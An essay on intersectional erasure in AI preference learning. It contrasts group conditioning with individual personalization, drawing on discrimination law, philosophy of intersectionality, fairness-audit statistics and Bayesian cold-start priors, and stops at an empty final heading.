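# Individual personalization versus group conditioning as a remedy for intersectional erasure in AI

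## What intersectional erasure is and the two remedies proposed

Intersectional erasure occurs when summarizing each group separately hides the views of people who belong to several groups at once, or the harms they suffer. The idea comes from American discrimination law. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers tune these models on many people's judgments and often check the result one demographic group at a time. One proposed remedy gives the model a finer description of the user's group, and the other adapts the model to each user individually.

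### The General Motors case

In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant, where the company and the union followed a "last hired-first fired" rule. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. None of the women in the room that made seats and upholstery was Black. The plant then hired more Black women, mostly in 1973, and by the end of that year they were 155 of about 8,500 employees. When a recession hit in January 1974, the plant cut its workforce by about a quarter. It laid off everyone hired after May 24, 1968, which included every Black woman in production.

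A year before the appeal, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976) that the women could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The judge rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so in his view the seniority rule could not be perpetuating an earlier exclusion. He dismissed the race claim without prejudice and suggested that the women join another race suit already pending against the company. When their lawyers objected that theirs was not purely a race case, he answered that a protected class of Black women would open a "Pandora's box" of further classes. The appeals court affirmed part of the result on other grounds, reversed the rest, and said that it did not entirely share the trial court's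 reasoning.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made that reasoning famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). The women whom General Motors had hired before 1964 were white. It was therefore true that the company had hired women as a group, but this did not answer the plaintiffs' complaint, yet it defeated their sex claim. On Crenshaw's reading, the court let white women's experience define sex discrimination and Black men's experience define race discrimination, which protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. She also discusses *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which the courts refused to let a Black woman represent all the women at her company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, a sample too small to prove much.

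Disadvantages do not always simply add up. Crenshaw says that Black women's experience sometimes resembles white women's, sometimes Black men's, sometimes the sum of both, and sometimes neither. *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, by the philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva, gives earnings data that support this. In the United States in 2013, white women earned 78% of what white men earned, Black men about 75%, and Black women 64%. Subtracting both single-group gaps from 100% would have predicted about 53% for Black women. The paper also describes a hiring experiment in which participants recommended a higher starting salary for a straight white applicant than for a straight Black one or a gay white one, but no higher than for a gay Black one. Someone who knows only the two single-group figures cannot work out the figure for the intersection, and may not know whether a guess is too high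 or too low.

### The same problem in a model's values

Suppose a developer asks 90 people whether an assistant should give answer X or answer Y to a contested question. Forty belong only to group P, forty only to group Q, and ten to both.

| Set of people | Number | Prefer X | Prefer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P | 40 | 36 (90%) | 4 |
| Only Q | 40 | 36 (90%) | 4 |
| Both P and Q | 10 | 2 (20%) | 8 |
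| All of P | 50 | 38 (76%) | 12 |
| All of Q | 50 | 38 (76%) | 12 |

A model that always gives X satisfies 76% of P, 76% of Q and 74 of the 90 people overall, so an audit by group shows that it serves the two groups equally well. But it fails eight of the ten people who belong to both. Adding the second label to a user's description does not help if the system has only the two group summaries, since both indicate X.

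Averaging the two groups also gives the wrong total. It counts the ten people twice and arrives at 76% for X, when the true share in the whole population is 82%. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out more generally that the usual formula for combining groups holds only when the groups do not overlap. They also give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and a model swaps the two figures. The model matches the population's overall 50% exactly but misrepresents both groups.

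The obvious fix is to treat "P and Q" as its own group and give its members Y. This serves eight of the ten. The other two, who prefer X, got the right answer before the fix and now get the wrong one, because the system follows the majority of a smaller group instead of the majority of a larger one. A developer could look for a further trait that sets these two apart, but it is disputed whether such division has a natural stopping point before it reaches the individual. Data soon run short in any case, since, as Wu and Bodhwani observe, an estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate by gender alone.

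A model given the finer label may also fail to use it well. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that demographic descriptions, including intersectional ones, bring instruction-tuned models closer to majority groups and further from minority ones. A model can also match a group's average while being wrong about every member in the same direction, a possibility that *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) discusses at length. Personalization could help the two people whom the finer group fails, because a system that asked them, or watched what they chose, would not need to know which group they were in.

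### How a model learns preferences

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then adjust it with human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores how much people will prefer a given answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes this as the canonical method and notes that some later methods fit the language model to the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

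The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. If $r(X)$ and $r(Y)$ are the scores of the two answers, then

$$
\Pr(X \text{ chosen over } Y) = \frac{e^{r(X)}}{e^{r(X)} + e^{r(Y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(X) - r(Y))}}.
$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a score 1 higher for X predicts that about 73% of people will choose X. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If each of the 90 people in the example judges the pair once, the best fit is the difference that reproduces the observed share of 74 in 90, which is $\ln(74/16) \approx 1.53$ in favour of X. A reward model fitted only to the ten people in both groups would give a difference of $\ln(2/8) \approx -1.39$, which favours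 Y.

This form of the formula has no term for who is choosing. Eight people's preference for Y slightly reduces X's lead in the pooled score, and the language model then learns to favour X for everybody. Both remedies add a term for who is choosing, so that the score depends on a group $g$ or a user $u$ as well as the answer.

A model can be conditioned on a group through its prompt or through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did both for 13 American groups. For the prompt version, they placed one line naming the user's group before each request. For the weights version, they trained a small add-on to the model for each group, using pairs of replies built from opinion surveys. In each pair, the "chosen" reply argued for the group's most common answer and the "rejected" reply argued for a different one.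 Each group is defined along only one axis, such as gender, income or political leaning. A question entered a group's training data only if more than 30 members had answered it, which is a sensible way to limit noise.

In the invented example, that recipe would mark X as the chosen reply for P and for Q. The 12 dissenters in each group would have no effect on the choice, not even the slight reduction that pooling allowed them. The ten people who belong to both groups would be too few to form a training set.

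A developer can add an individual's record at the same places, by putting the user's past conversations into the prompt or giving the reward model some user-specific parameters. *T-POP* (2025) takes a third route. It collects a new user's choices between pairs of answers as the user makes them, and uses them to steer the model as it writes, without changing the model's weights.

### The two remedies and the first guess

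Group conditioning means adapting a model's answers to a demographic description of the user, by prompt or by training. Individual personalization means adapting them to evidence about one user, such as stated values, choices or past conversations. The two differ in the kind of evidence used, regardless of who supplies it. If a user mentions that she is a Catholic nurse and the model shifts toward the views it associates with Catholic nurses, that is group conditioning, even though she volunteered the facts. Giving her blunt answers because she asked for them is personalization.

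In practice many systems are hybrids, because personalization has to start somewhere. Engineers call the period in which a system has little or no evidence about a new user the cold start. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, give it an exact form. They describe each user by a list of weights $w$, which record how much that person cares about price, time and so on; with two options on offer, their model of choice has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. The system begins with a prior $\Pr(w)$, meaning what it assumes about the user before it has evidence from that user. Once the user has made a set of choices $C$, Bayes' rule turns that assumption into a revised one:

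$$
\Pr(w \mid C) = \frac{\Pr(C \mid w)\,\Pr(w)}{\Pr(C)}.
$$

When $C$ is empty, the left-hand side equals the prior, so what the system does for a newcomer isn't based on the newcomer's own choices. The prior still influences the estimate while those choices are few.

Developers usually build a prior by fitting the distribution of weights to earlier users, and they may shift its centre according to the new user's traits. This is group conditioning at the first step and personalization afterwards. Arcanjo and colleagues replace the earlier users with a language model's guess. In one test they described a Swiss traveller to the model by her sex, age band, income band and purpose of travel, among other details, and asked it how much she would pay to save an hour. On most of their seven datasets, however, a prior obtained without any description of the user worked almost as well as one obtained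 with it. The datasets concern purchases and journeys, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to contested values, but it suggests that a useful first guess need not rely on demographics.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different hybrid, which asks a new user a few questions and infers the rest of their preferences from the answers. It learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together; people who want detailed explanations, for instance, often want worked examples too. The system uses no demographic labels, but it may wrongly infer the preferences it didn't ask about when a user's tastes combine in an uncommon way. This is close to the original problem, with tastes in place of groups. Bose and colleagues add that a cold start also recurs for users with a long history whenever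 a new task depends on preferences that their past conversations never touched.

A prior is easily confused with a default, which is the behaviour a user gets when no personalization is applied. Users get the default when they switch off a chatbot's memory or use a product that offers no personalization. In the P-and-Q example, the default is X.

### What can be erased

So far, the risk has been that a person's preference between two answers is ignored. Personalization directly targets this problem, and its success is fairly easy to measure by checking whether the eight people who want Y get it.

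Personalizing an assistant to each individual can miss harms distinctive to a group. The pattern at General Motors showed up only when someone counted Black women together; each plaintiff, considered alone, was a recent hire who lost her job under a seniority rule. An assistant perfectly fitted to each of the five plaintiffs might have answered her questions about her layoff satisfactorily without revealing the pattern. Such harms can also differ in kind from anything the larger groups suffer. Gasdaglis and Madva cite an example from a later article by Crenshaw, in which undocumented women in the United States who face domestic violence do not call the police because the police might have them deported. Neither undocumented men nor documented women are in that position, and a record of which chatbot answers these women prefer would be unlikely to reveal it.

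Finally, a group can lose its voice in setting the rules. The plaintiff in *Moore* lost the standing to speak for women at her company, a different loss from having her preferences misread. For an AI system, the comparable decisions are which questions raters see, what the default is and what the system refuses to do for anyone. Tailoring answers to a user gives them no more say in these decisions. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers that draw on intersectionality and found that most had reduced it to a metric computed over subgroups, with little discussion of power outside the development process. The sample was small and came from a single search, and the coding involved judgment. The paper does not reject subgroup metrics, but it calls for people harmed by a system to take part in designing it.

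These losses require different kinds of evidence. Wu and Bodhwani stress that accurately predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents a population's disagreements, and the reverse does not follow either. It is unclear whether individual personalization avoids intersectional erasure at all, since a system must guess about each new user from patterns it learned from others. It is also unclear how much personalization weakens shared norms and protection against manipulation.

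## The argument that ever smaller groups should end in the individual

In the example of groups P and Q, giving the overlap its own answer still failed two of the ten people in it. A developer could keep dividing groups by the traits that set such people apart until every user is a group of one, which would turn group conditioning into individual personalization. Feminist scholars described this progression toward the individual in the 1990s and 2000s and saw it as a threat to their own work. Whether it is a good argument for personalization depends on the reason to keep dividing and on which kind of erasure one wants to prevent.

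### The regress, step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A summary of one group can misrepresent members who also belong to another, so anyone who considers race must consider gender with it.
2. Nothing in that reason is special to race and gender. It applies equally to class, disability, religion, age and an open-ended list of other traits.
3. No group is therefore safe to summarize while some further trait divides its members.
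4. Some further trait always does, until each group holds one person.
5. So the right unit is the individual.

The Black women's case against General Motors is the standard support for the first premise. Gasdaglis and Madva support the second with research on pay. One study of American earnings concluded that the effects of race and gender each depend on the other. If that is a reason to study race and gender together, it is equally a reason to add sexuality, because gay men earn less on average than straight men, while lesbians earn more than straight women.

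The fourth premise is partly arithmetic, since $n$ yes-or-no traits have $2^n$ possible combinations. Kong (2022) points out in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that thirty such traits already give more than a billion combinations, so many would describe a couple of people or nobody. Thirty-three traits would give more combinations than there are people alive.

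In law, the consequences seem perverse. Intersectionality should have let Black women sue as Black women, but if every difference between people changes the nature of the discrimination they suffer, it would be nearly impossible for anyone to sue as a member of any group. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine twelve Asian American women who allege race-based sexual harassment. The employer could reply that a middle-class woman of Vietnamese heritage and a working-class woman of Chinese heritage cannot have suffered the same wrong, which would leave the twelve without a common claim.

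The legal scholar Nancy Ehrenreich, whose 2002 article Gasdaglis and Madva quote, feared that in politics groups would split until only individuals remained, and that nobody could then criticize a hierarchy between groups. She also described what she called a "zero sum" problem. As *Reconceptualizing Women for Intersectional Feminism* (Kong, 2019) summarizes it, a movement cannot advance the interests of all its subgroups at once, for instance those of poor and affluent women. Iris Marion Young had argued in 1994, without using the word "intersectionality", that treating people only as individuals hides oppression, because oppression works through institutions that sort people into groups. Both writers thought that if an argument ends in the individual, that counts against the argument. Their objection concerns recognizing harms and organizing against them, and doesn't address whether a person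 gets the answer she wants from a machine.

Someone who builds chatbots may not find the conclusion absurd, because software can keep a separate record for each user, which a court or a political movement cannot. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training optimizes for an average user who may not exist. The paper starts from disagreement among raters and does not use the regress to ever smaller groups, but the regress would clearly support its position, since if every group summary erases somebody, developers should stop summarizing groups.

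### Why the division does not stop at one person

Gasdaglis and Madva think that anyone who accepts the premises cannot stop at the individual either. They imagine a woman named Reema, whose interests and experiences differ depending on whether she is employed or unemployed, young or old, single or in a committed relationship, and the only member of a minority in a room or one of many. By the reasoning of the second premise, a summary of Reema can erase her as she is when unemployed. The division would end in isolated points of space and time, about which nobody could generalize.

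Gârbacea reports the same variation as a practical fact about users. The same person may want something different when exploring a topic casually than when making a critical decision, and a novice's preferences change with expertise. Gârbacea proposes a system that adapts to the situation as well as to the person. That is a sensible engineering aim, but it conflicts with the idea that the individual is the natural place to stop dividing groups. A system has to pool data from a user's different moments, as it pools data from different users, because any one moment or user supplies too little evidence.

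A defender of personalization can answer that individuals are special for other reasons. A person can state what she wants and object when the system gets it wrong, and she has to live with the result. These are good practical and moral reasons to treat individuals as a unit, but they do not come from the regress. If such reasons can determine where division stops, they may also justify stopping at a group, for instance when twelve women need to bring one claim.

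### A guide to inquiry instead of a theory of groups

Gasdaglis and Madva trace the regress to treating intersectionality as a general law, under which every social category depends on every other. The regress then starts before anyone has looked at evidence. Such a law also undermines itself, because it starts as a claim about groups but implies that there are none. They propose treating intersectionality instead as what Kant called a regulative principle, under which inquirers look for something without assuming they will find it. For example, a zoologist who has classed dogs, wolves and coyotes as canines should look for differences among them and for features canines share with cats, but may not find either.

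Under their maxim, researchers and activists should treat existing ways of classifying people "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing" in order to reveal and resist injustice. Dividing people more finely is not enough to satisfy it. The Kinsey scale, for example, replaced a two-way division of male sexuality with seven points but did not cross sexuality with any other classification.

David Pedulla's hiring experiment, in which the gay Black applicant escaped a salary penalty, illustrates the maxim. Pedulla also measured how threatening and how feminine participants found each applicant. People stereotype Black men as threatening and gay men as feminine, and the two stereotypes offset each other for the gay Black applicant. Studying a small subgroup therefore produced a general explanation, which splitting the subgroup further would not have supplied.

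Gasdaglis and Madva's political example is the movement of undocumented young immigrants in the United States in the early 2010s. Its members borrowed the practice of coming out from gay activism by publicly declaring their legal status. They also set up projects for members who were both undocumented and gay. Veronica Terriquez, who studied the movement, found tentative evidence that these members were more active than their straight peers. Attention to a subgroup did not break up the movement, despite Ehrenreich's fear that it would.

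On this reading, the fourth premise holds sometimes but not always. Counting shows that one more trait can divide almost any group, but we need evidence to tell whether the division reveals anything, and sometimes it won't. A true statement about Black women can stand until someone finds that it hides a difference that matters. Intersectionality then gives no reason to expect every inquiry to end at the individual.

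This blocks the step more convincingly for harms and for political voice than for preferences. In the P-and-Q example, an auditor following the maxim would cross the two labels and find that 80% of the overlap want Y. The auditor might then search further and find nothing that distinguishes the two who want X. They would disagree with the other eight, as members of any group do, and injustice need not be the cause. Personalization would still help them, but the case for it would rest on ordinary disagreement within groups, which surveys can measure, and not on the regress. The maxim also gives a developer no rule for when to stop. Gasdaglis and Madva welcome the endless supply of new questions as productive, and for scholars it probably is, but an audit needs a fixed list of groups.

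Other philosophers object to different parts of this argument. In a dissertation, Kong replies to Ehrenreich that the regress treats each identity as fixed and as having one meaning, so that every added identity divides a group cleanly. In practice, Kong argues, people comply with an identity, negotiate it or contest it. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality*, argues that a narrow category does not abolish the broad ones it combines. Bernstein quotes the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, who wrote about being stopped while entering a hotel because people assume that a Nigerian woman alone there is a sex worker. A man would have had no trouble, so her gender still partly explains what happened. Bernstein accepts that a very narrow category helps us understand one person's situation, but a theory made only of such categories could not describe obstacles that many women share.

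### Why fairness measures fail in very small groups

Even someone who wanted to check fairness in ever smaller groups could not do it with the usual measures. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write the typical measure as

$$
|m(G) - m(\cdot)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every group } G.
$$

Here $m(G)$ is how well a model performs for group $G$, for instance the share of members for whom its prediction is correct. $m(\cdot)$ is how well it performs for everybody, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap the auditor tolerates. Three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities make 2,592 groups, without counting age. Few audits will have enough cases to estimate $m(G)$ for each group.

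In a group of one person with one prediction, $m(G)$ is either 0 or 1. If a model is right for 85% of people, each person differs from the average by either 0.15 or 0.85. At any tolerance below 0.15, every individual therefore counts as a violation, and the measure no longer distinguishes people the model got right from people it got wrong.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each gap by the group's share of the data, so that small and noisy groups count less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this may lower the standard for the people an audit should protect. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has essentially no protection, because even the largest possible gap falls below the limit once it is weighted. Collecting more data about a group can also turn a pass into a fail. If a model is right for 15% of a small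 group and 85% of people overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.014 when it makes up 2%. If the rule were applied to groups of one in any sizeable dataset, it would protect nobody, because each person's share of the data would be too small.

Their own proposal drops the demand that groups fare equally. An auditor asks instead whether the model is good enough for each group, meaning that its performance reaches some level $c$, and allows for uncertainty. For a group with $n_G$ cases the auditor computes the range

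$$
m(G) \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(G)\,(1-m(G))}{n_G}}.
$$

An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair unless the top of some group's range lies below $c$. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair unless the bottom of every group's range lies above $c$. The choice between them is partly moral, because a lack of data helps the developer under the optimist's test and hurts the developer under the pessimist's.

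Suppose that the 90 people in the P-and-Q example are a sample from a larger population, and set $c$ at 0.7. A model that always answers X satisfies 36 of the 40 people who belong only to P, which gives a range of about 0.82 to 0.98. For the ten people in both groups, the range is roughly 0 to 0.41. All of it is below $c$, so the optimist and the pessimist agree that the model fails them, even though the sample is tiny. If the model had satisfied five of the ten, the range would have been 0.24 to 0.76, which includes $c$, and the two would disagree.

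The method fails with a single case, because the square root is zero and the range shrinks to a point, which wrongly implies certainty. The simple version also does not correct for the number of tests. If the model's true performance were exactly 0.7 for all 2,592 groups, about 130 of them would fail the optimist's test by chance.

These calculations assume one outcome per person. For preferences, personalization has a real advantage because a chatbot can collect many choices from the same user. But a person is usually laid off or refused a loan only once, so detecting a pattern like the one at General Motors still requires comparing groups.

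### Structures of power

Ovalle and colleagues doubt that partitions of any size capture what intersectionality is about. Of the 30 papers they reviewed, 97% engaged at least minimally with complexity, which computer scientists often understand as a large number of overlapping groups, but only 53% engaged with power. One of the papers addressed intersectional fairness by combining a dataset's ethnicity and marital status columns into a variable called "EthnicMarital". Such a variable can help locate a gap, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists or who could close it. Ovalle and colleagues add that papers that do discuss power often attribute it to the algorithm and leave out the people who design it.

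Kong makes a similar point about face recognition. In an audit Kong cites, commercial systems made errors on 20.8% to 34.7% of Black women and on at most 0.3% of white men. Giving Black women their own label exposes the gap but does not explain why the image collections held so few of their faces. Kong suggests that the reasons lie in the assumptions and working conditions of the people who collect the images, and in who gets hired to build the systems. In Kong's view, dividing groups down to individuals would not help, because treating all individuals equally ignores race and gender, and it is unclear how that could correct a bias against women of color.

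Kong also retells the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans person, at airport scanners. The operator must press a button for male or female, and the software then flags any difference from its model of that body, so Costanza-Chock sets off an alarm either way. A personalized scanner that stored Costanza-Chock's measurements might stop these alarms. But the operator would still have to choose male or female, and the next nonbinary passenger without stored measurements would set off the same alarm.

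This objection is strong if the concern is that personalization hides a shared harm or leaves the same people setting the rules. It has little force against personalization as a way of giving people the answers they want, because an assistant cannot work out whether a particular user likes blunt advice from an account of how racism and sexism interact.

### Whether minorities gain at no cost to others

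Gârbacea's argument for personalization concerns those answers. Some people are in the minority on directness, formality and level of detail all at once, so a model trained on pooled choices gets all three wrong for them. They are part of a preference minority, users whose choices usually differ from the majority's, whatever their demographic group. Gârbacea claims that personalization serves these users much better without making service worse for anyone whose tastes match the majority's. That would be a Pareto improvement, the economists' term for a change that helps some people and hurts no one.

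With perfect knowledge of each user, the claim holds in the P-and-Q example. The pooled answer satisfied 74 of the 90 people, and personalization would satisfy all 90. If the system instead guessed each person's preference correctly 95% of the time, it would satisfy about 85. About 15 of the 16 who wanted Y would now get it, but about four of the 74 who had been getting what they wanted no longer would. This isn't a Pareto improvement, though most people would call it a good trade. A cautious design could avoid many of these losses by departing from the default only on strong evidence from the user, but newcomers who want Y would then get X for longer.

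The evidence that Gârbacea cites does not show how common such losses are. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language tasks, personalized models outperformed ordinary ones by 15–30%. An average gain can include losses for some users, and it does not show whether the people who gained were in a minority. Gârbacea concedes that the cold start remains a challenge but regards it as an engineering problem. One suggestion is to reduce the need for new data by reusing existing demographic opinion surveys, but the system's first guess about a user could then rely on group summaries again.

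The claim is also more plausible for some behaviours than for others. Gârbacea would personalize style, tone and technical level freely, personalize value-laden topics only with safeguards, and never personalize factual accuracy. If one user gets short answers and another gets long ones, neither is likely to affect the other.

### Preferences shaped by subordination

Personalization assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Philosophers question this for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to the options open to them. For example, a woman who grew up where no women went to university may sincerely not want to go. Suppose the eight people in the overlap prefer Y because discrimination has closed off whatever X recommends. Personalization gives them Y, and they report that they are satisfied. The system no longer ignores their preference,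 but their satisfaction makes the discrimination harder to notice.

Such cases are hard to recognize from the outside. Kong's dissertation discusses a Korean American girl, Lisa, who told interviewers that Asian classmates would think her "whitewashed" if she spoke up in class. A system that learned from her conduct might record a preference for staying quiet. That could be an error, since she may want to speak up but be yielding to pressure. In another set of interviews, a Korean immigrant named Heesu said openly that her husband should become more American, by which she meant less patriarchal. Kong argues that wishes like hers resist male dominance while reinforcing an image of Asians as inferior to white people.

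Overriding such wishes would create a different problem. To conclude that Heesu's preference is a product of subordination, an assistant would probably have to reason from her being a Korean immigrant woman, which is also group conditioning, and condescending. People who live under constraints often understand their situation better than an outsider does. When someone asks for help with a letter, an assistant has good reason to take the request at face value, but less reason to treat it as evidence of what that person will always want.

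Gârbacea raises the same problem without using the philosophical term. Gârbacea treats the ability to form, evaluate and revise preferences as part of autonomy, and argues that a system that fits users' present wishes too closely may remove the friction that leads people to reconsider them. Over time, it might also shift users' wishes toward what is commercially useful while appearing only to satisfy them. Gârbacea recommends that users be able to inspect and reset their profiles, and that systems keep showing them diverse views.

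Diverse views help only if they include the alternative that a person lacks. Lisa and Heesu both faced a choice between an Asian identity that came with deference to men and a white one that came with equality. Asian American feminist groups have since rejected that choice, as more women recognized that racism and sexism together had produced it. An assistant fitted to Lisa's past behavior and another fitted to Heesu's stated wishes could each keep offering one of the same two identities.

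## The mathematics of averaging, grouping and guessing about a new user

A single answer for everyone fails the users who disagree with the majority. Personalization and group conditioning both try to serve some of these users, and a short inequality shows how many they could serve if the system knew what each user wanted. A system that has to guess will do worse, especially for users whose preferences are far from its prior.

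### What averaging loses

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, treat the choice between two answers as a game. The player picks X or Y, chance then picks a user, and the player wins if that user prefers the answer picked. Let $z$ be the probability that a given user prefers X, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over users. The best plan is to pick whichever answer is more popular overall. If the player learns who the user is before choosing, the best plan is to pick whichever answer that user is likelier to prefer, and this can't do worse:

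$$
\mathbb{E}[\max(z,\,1-z)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[z],\,1-\mathbb{E}[z]).
$$

The inequality holds because a player who knows the user can always ignore that knowledge and play as before. For the same reason, a player who learns only the user's group does at least as well as one who learns nothing.

Take two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% prefer X and 20% prefer Y. In the second, 40% prefer X and 60% prefer Y.

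| What the system knows | What it gives | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | X to everybody | 60% |
| The user's group | X to the first group, Y to the second | 70% |
| The user's own preference | Each user's preferred answer | 100% |

Knowing the group helps only because the two groups have different majorities. If 60% of the second group preferred X, the system would give X to everybody with or without the label. This is why the labels P and Q, used one at a time, did not increase the number satisfied among the 90 people in the earlier example, whereas an answer for each intersection would raise it from 74 to 80.

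The 100% figure holds only if people always choose their preferred answer and the system has the correct preference for each person before it answers. If everyone chose their preferred answer only nine times in ten, the three figures would be 58%, 66% and 90%. A system that predicts each person's preference correctly less than 70% of the time would satisfy fewer people than one that uses only group membership.

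### How much weight a user's own evidence deserves

Statisticians combine a little evidence about one person with a lot of evidence about others through shrinkage, which pulls an estimate toward the prior's mean. Suppose that users differ in how blunt they want answers to be. Their true tastes have mean $\mu$ and variance $t$. Each observation of a user equals her true taste plus random noise with variance $s$. After $n$ observations with average $\bar{x}$, the system estimates her taste as

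$$
\hat{\theta} = w\,\bar{x} + (1-w)\,\mu .
$$

The weight $w$ has to balance two errors. Trusting the user's own data lets in noise, which contributes $w^2 s/n$ to the expected squared error. Trusting the prior ignores how she differs from other people, which contributes $(1-w)^2 t$ on average. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, so

$$
w\,\frac{s}{n} = (1-w)\,t, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{nt}{nt+s}.
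$$

With $t = 1$ and $s = 4$, a user whose true taste is 2 units from the prior mean fares as follows:

| Observations | Weight on her own data | Average misjudgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Shrinkage always biases the estimate toward the typical user. It can still help her at first, because a single observation is so noisy. After one observation, her expected squared error is 2.72 with shrinkage and 4 without it. After four, it is 1.25 with shrinkage and 1 without, so she would now do better if the system ignored the prior. Shrinkage lowers the average error across all users, but it raises the expected error for users with unusual tastes, specifically those whose squared distance from the mean exceeds $2t + s/n$.

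*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied shrinkage to 1,394 people in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers. The method estimates how each person uses the 0–100 rating scale, such as whether they rate everything high or spread their scores widely. It does not change which of two answers the model expects a person to prefer. Prediction error was 8.58% lower than with one adjustment for everybody, but it rose for 28.1% of raters. With about three ratings per person, the method did worse on average than treating everyone alike. The formula guarantees an average gain only when $t$ and $s$ are right, which is hard to ensure with so little data. Raj also warns that estimates shrink most for people with few ratings, so the method will flatten underrepresented groups more if their members rate less.

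If $t$ is small, even a perfect method gains little from personalization. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights in a reward model into a population mean and a personal deviation. On PRISM and a second dataset, Community Alignment, the personal part added no reliable accuracy. The method did recover individual differences that the researchers had planted in artificial data. The real differences in these datasets may therefore be small, or the model's features may be unable to express them.

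### Whom each prior misjudges

The formula does not specify whose average $\mu$ should be. In the earlier example of 90 people, a preference for X scores +1 and a preference for Y scores −1. The table shows how far the first guess is from three kinds of user under three priors.

| Prior centred on | First guess | In both groups, wants Y | In both groups, wants X | Only in P, wants Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
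| All 90 people | 0.64 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| All of P | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| The user's own intersection | −0.60 for both groups, 0.80 for only P | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The population prior is wrong for everyone who wants Y. A prior centred on P barely helps them. Guesses based on the averages for P and Q are slightly worse on average than guesses based on the population mean, because both group averages count the ten people in the overlap. The intersectional prior again helps eight of those ten people and makes the guesses worse for the other two. It is also further off for the four people in P alone who want Y, because the others in that group are now more uniform.

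A careful developer would also shrink an average of ten people. The same formula applies, where $n$ is the number of people in the intersection, $t$ is the variance between intersections and $s$ is the variance within one. Suppose $t$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.64. With ten people, the estimate for the intersection moves from −0.60 to −0.11, which still favours Y. With five people, four of whom want Y, it moves from −0.60 to +0.10, and the system gives all five X. Shrinkage can therefore erase a small intersection even when the system has a label for it and data on what its members want.

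The value of a group-centred prior depends on how much the groups differ. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that chose which comments to show people, starting from a language model's estimate of each comment's appeal. Separate estimates for women and men tracked the observed click rates more closely than a single estimate for everyone. These rates are averages for each comment, so they don't show how often the gendered estimate was wrong about a particular man or woman. For rating habits, by contrast, Raj tested six traits, including age, gender and education, and found only one reliable link, between gender and how high people's scores start, which explained less than 2% of the variation.

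A prior can also have several peaks, one for each common type of user. In the example, the peaks would be at +1 and −1, with 82% and 18% of the weight. The first guess is still 0.64, but the system learns faster. Suppose a user who wants Y gives sixteen noisy signals that average −1, with a noise variance of 4. Shrinkage toward the population mean puts her at −0.51. The two-peaked prior puts her almost exactly at −1, because one type fits her signals far better than the other. This prior works less well for people between the peaks. If someone is indifferent and her signals average zero, both types fit her equally well, and the estimate stays at 0.64 however many signals she gives. Wider peaks would reduce this problem, but the system would learn more slowly about everyone else.

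All of these priors come from earlier raters, and the number of raters matters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound doesn't shrink to zero even if each rater makes infinitely many choices, because people who weren't asked may differ from those who were. For a fixed budget of choices, the bound is tightest when every choice comes from a different rater. But learning which tastes go together takes at least two choices from the same person, so developers who want to learn this can't use a different rater for every choice.

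### Group patterns without group labels

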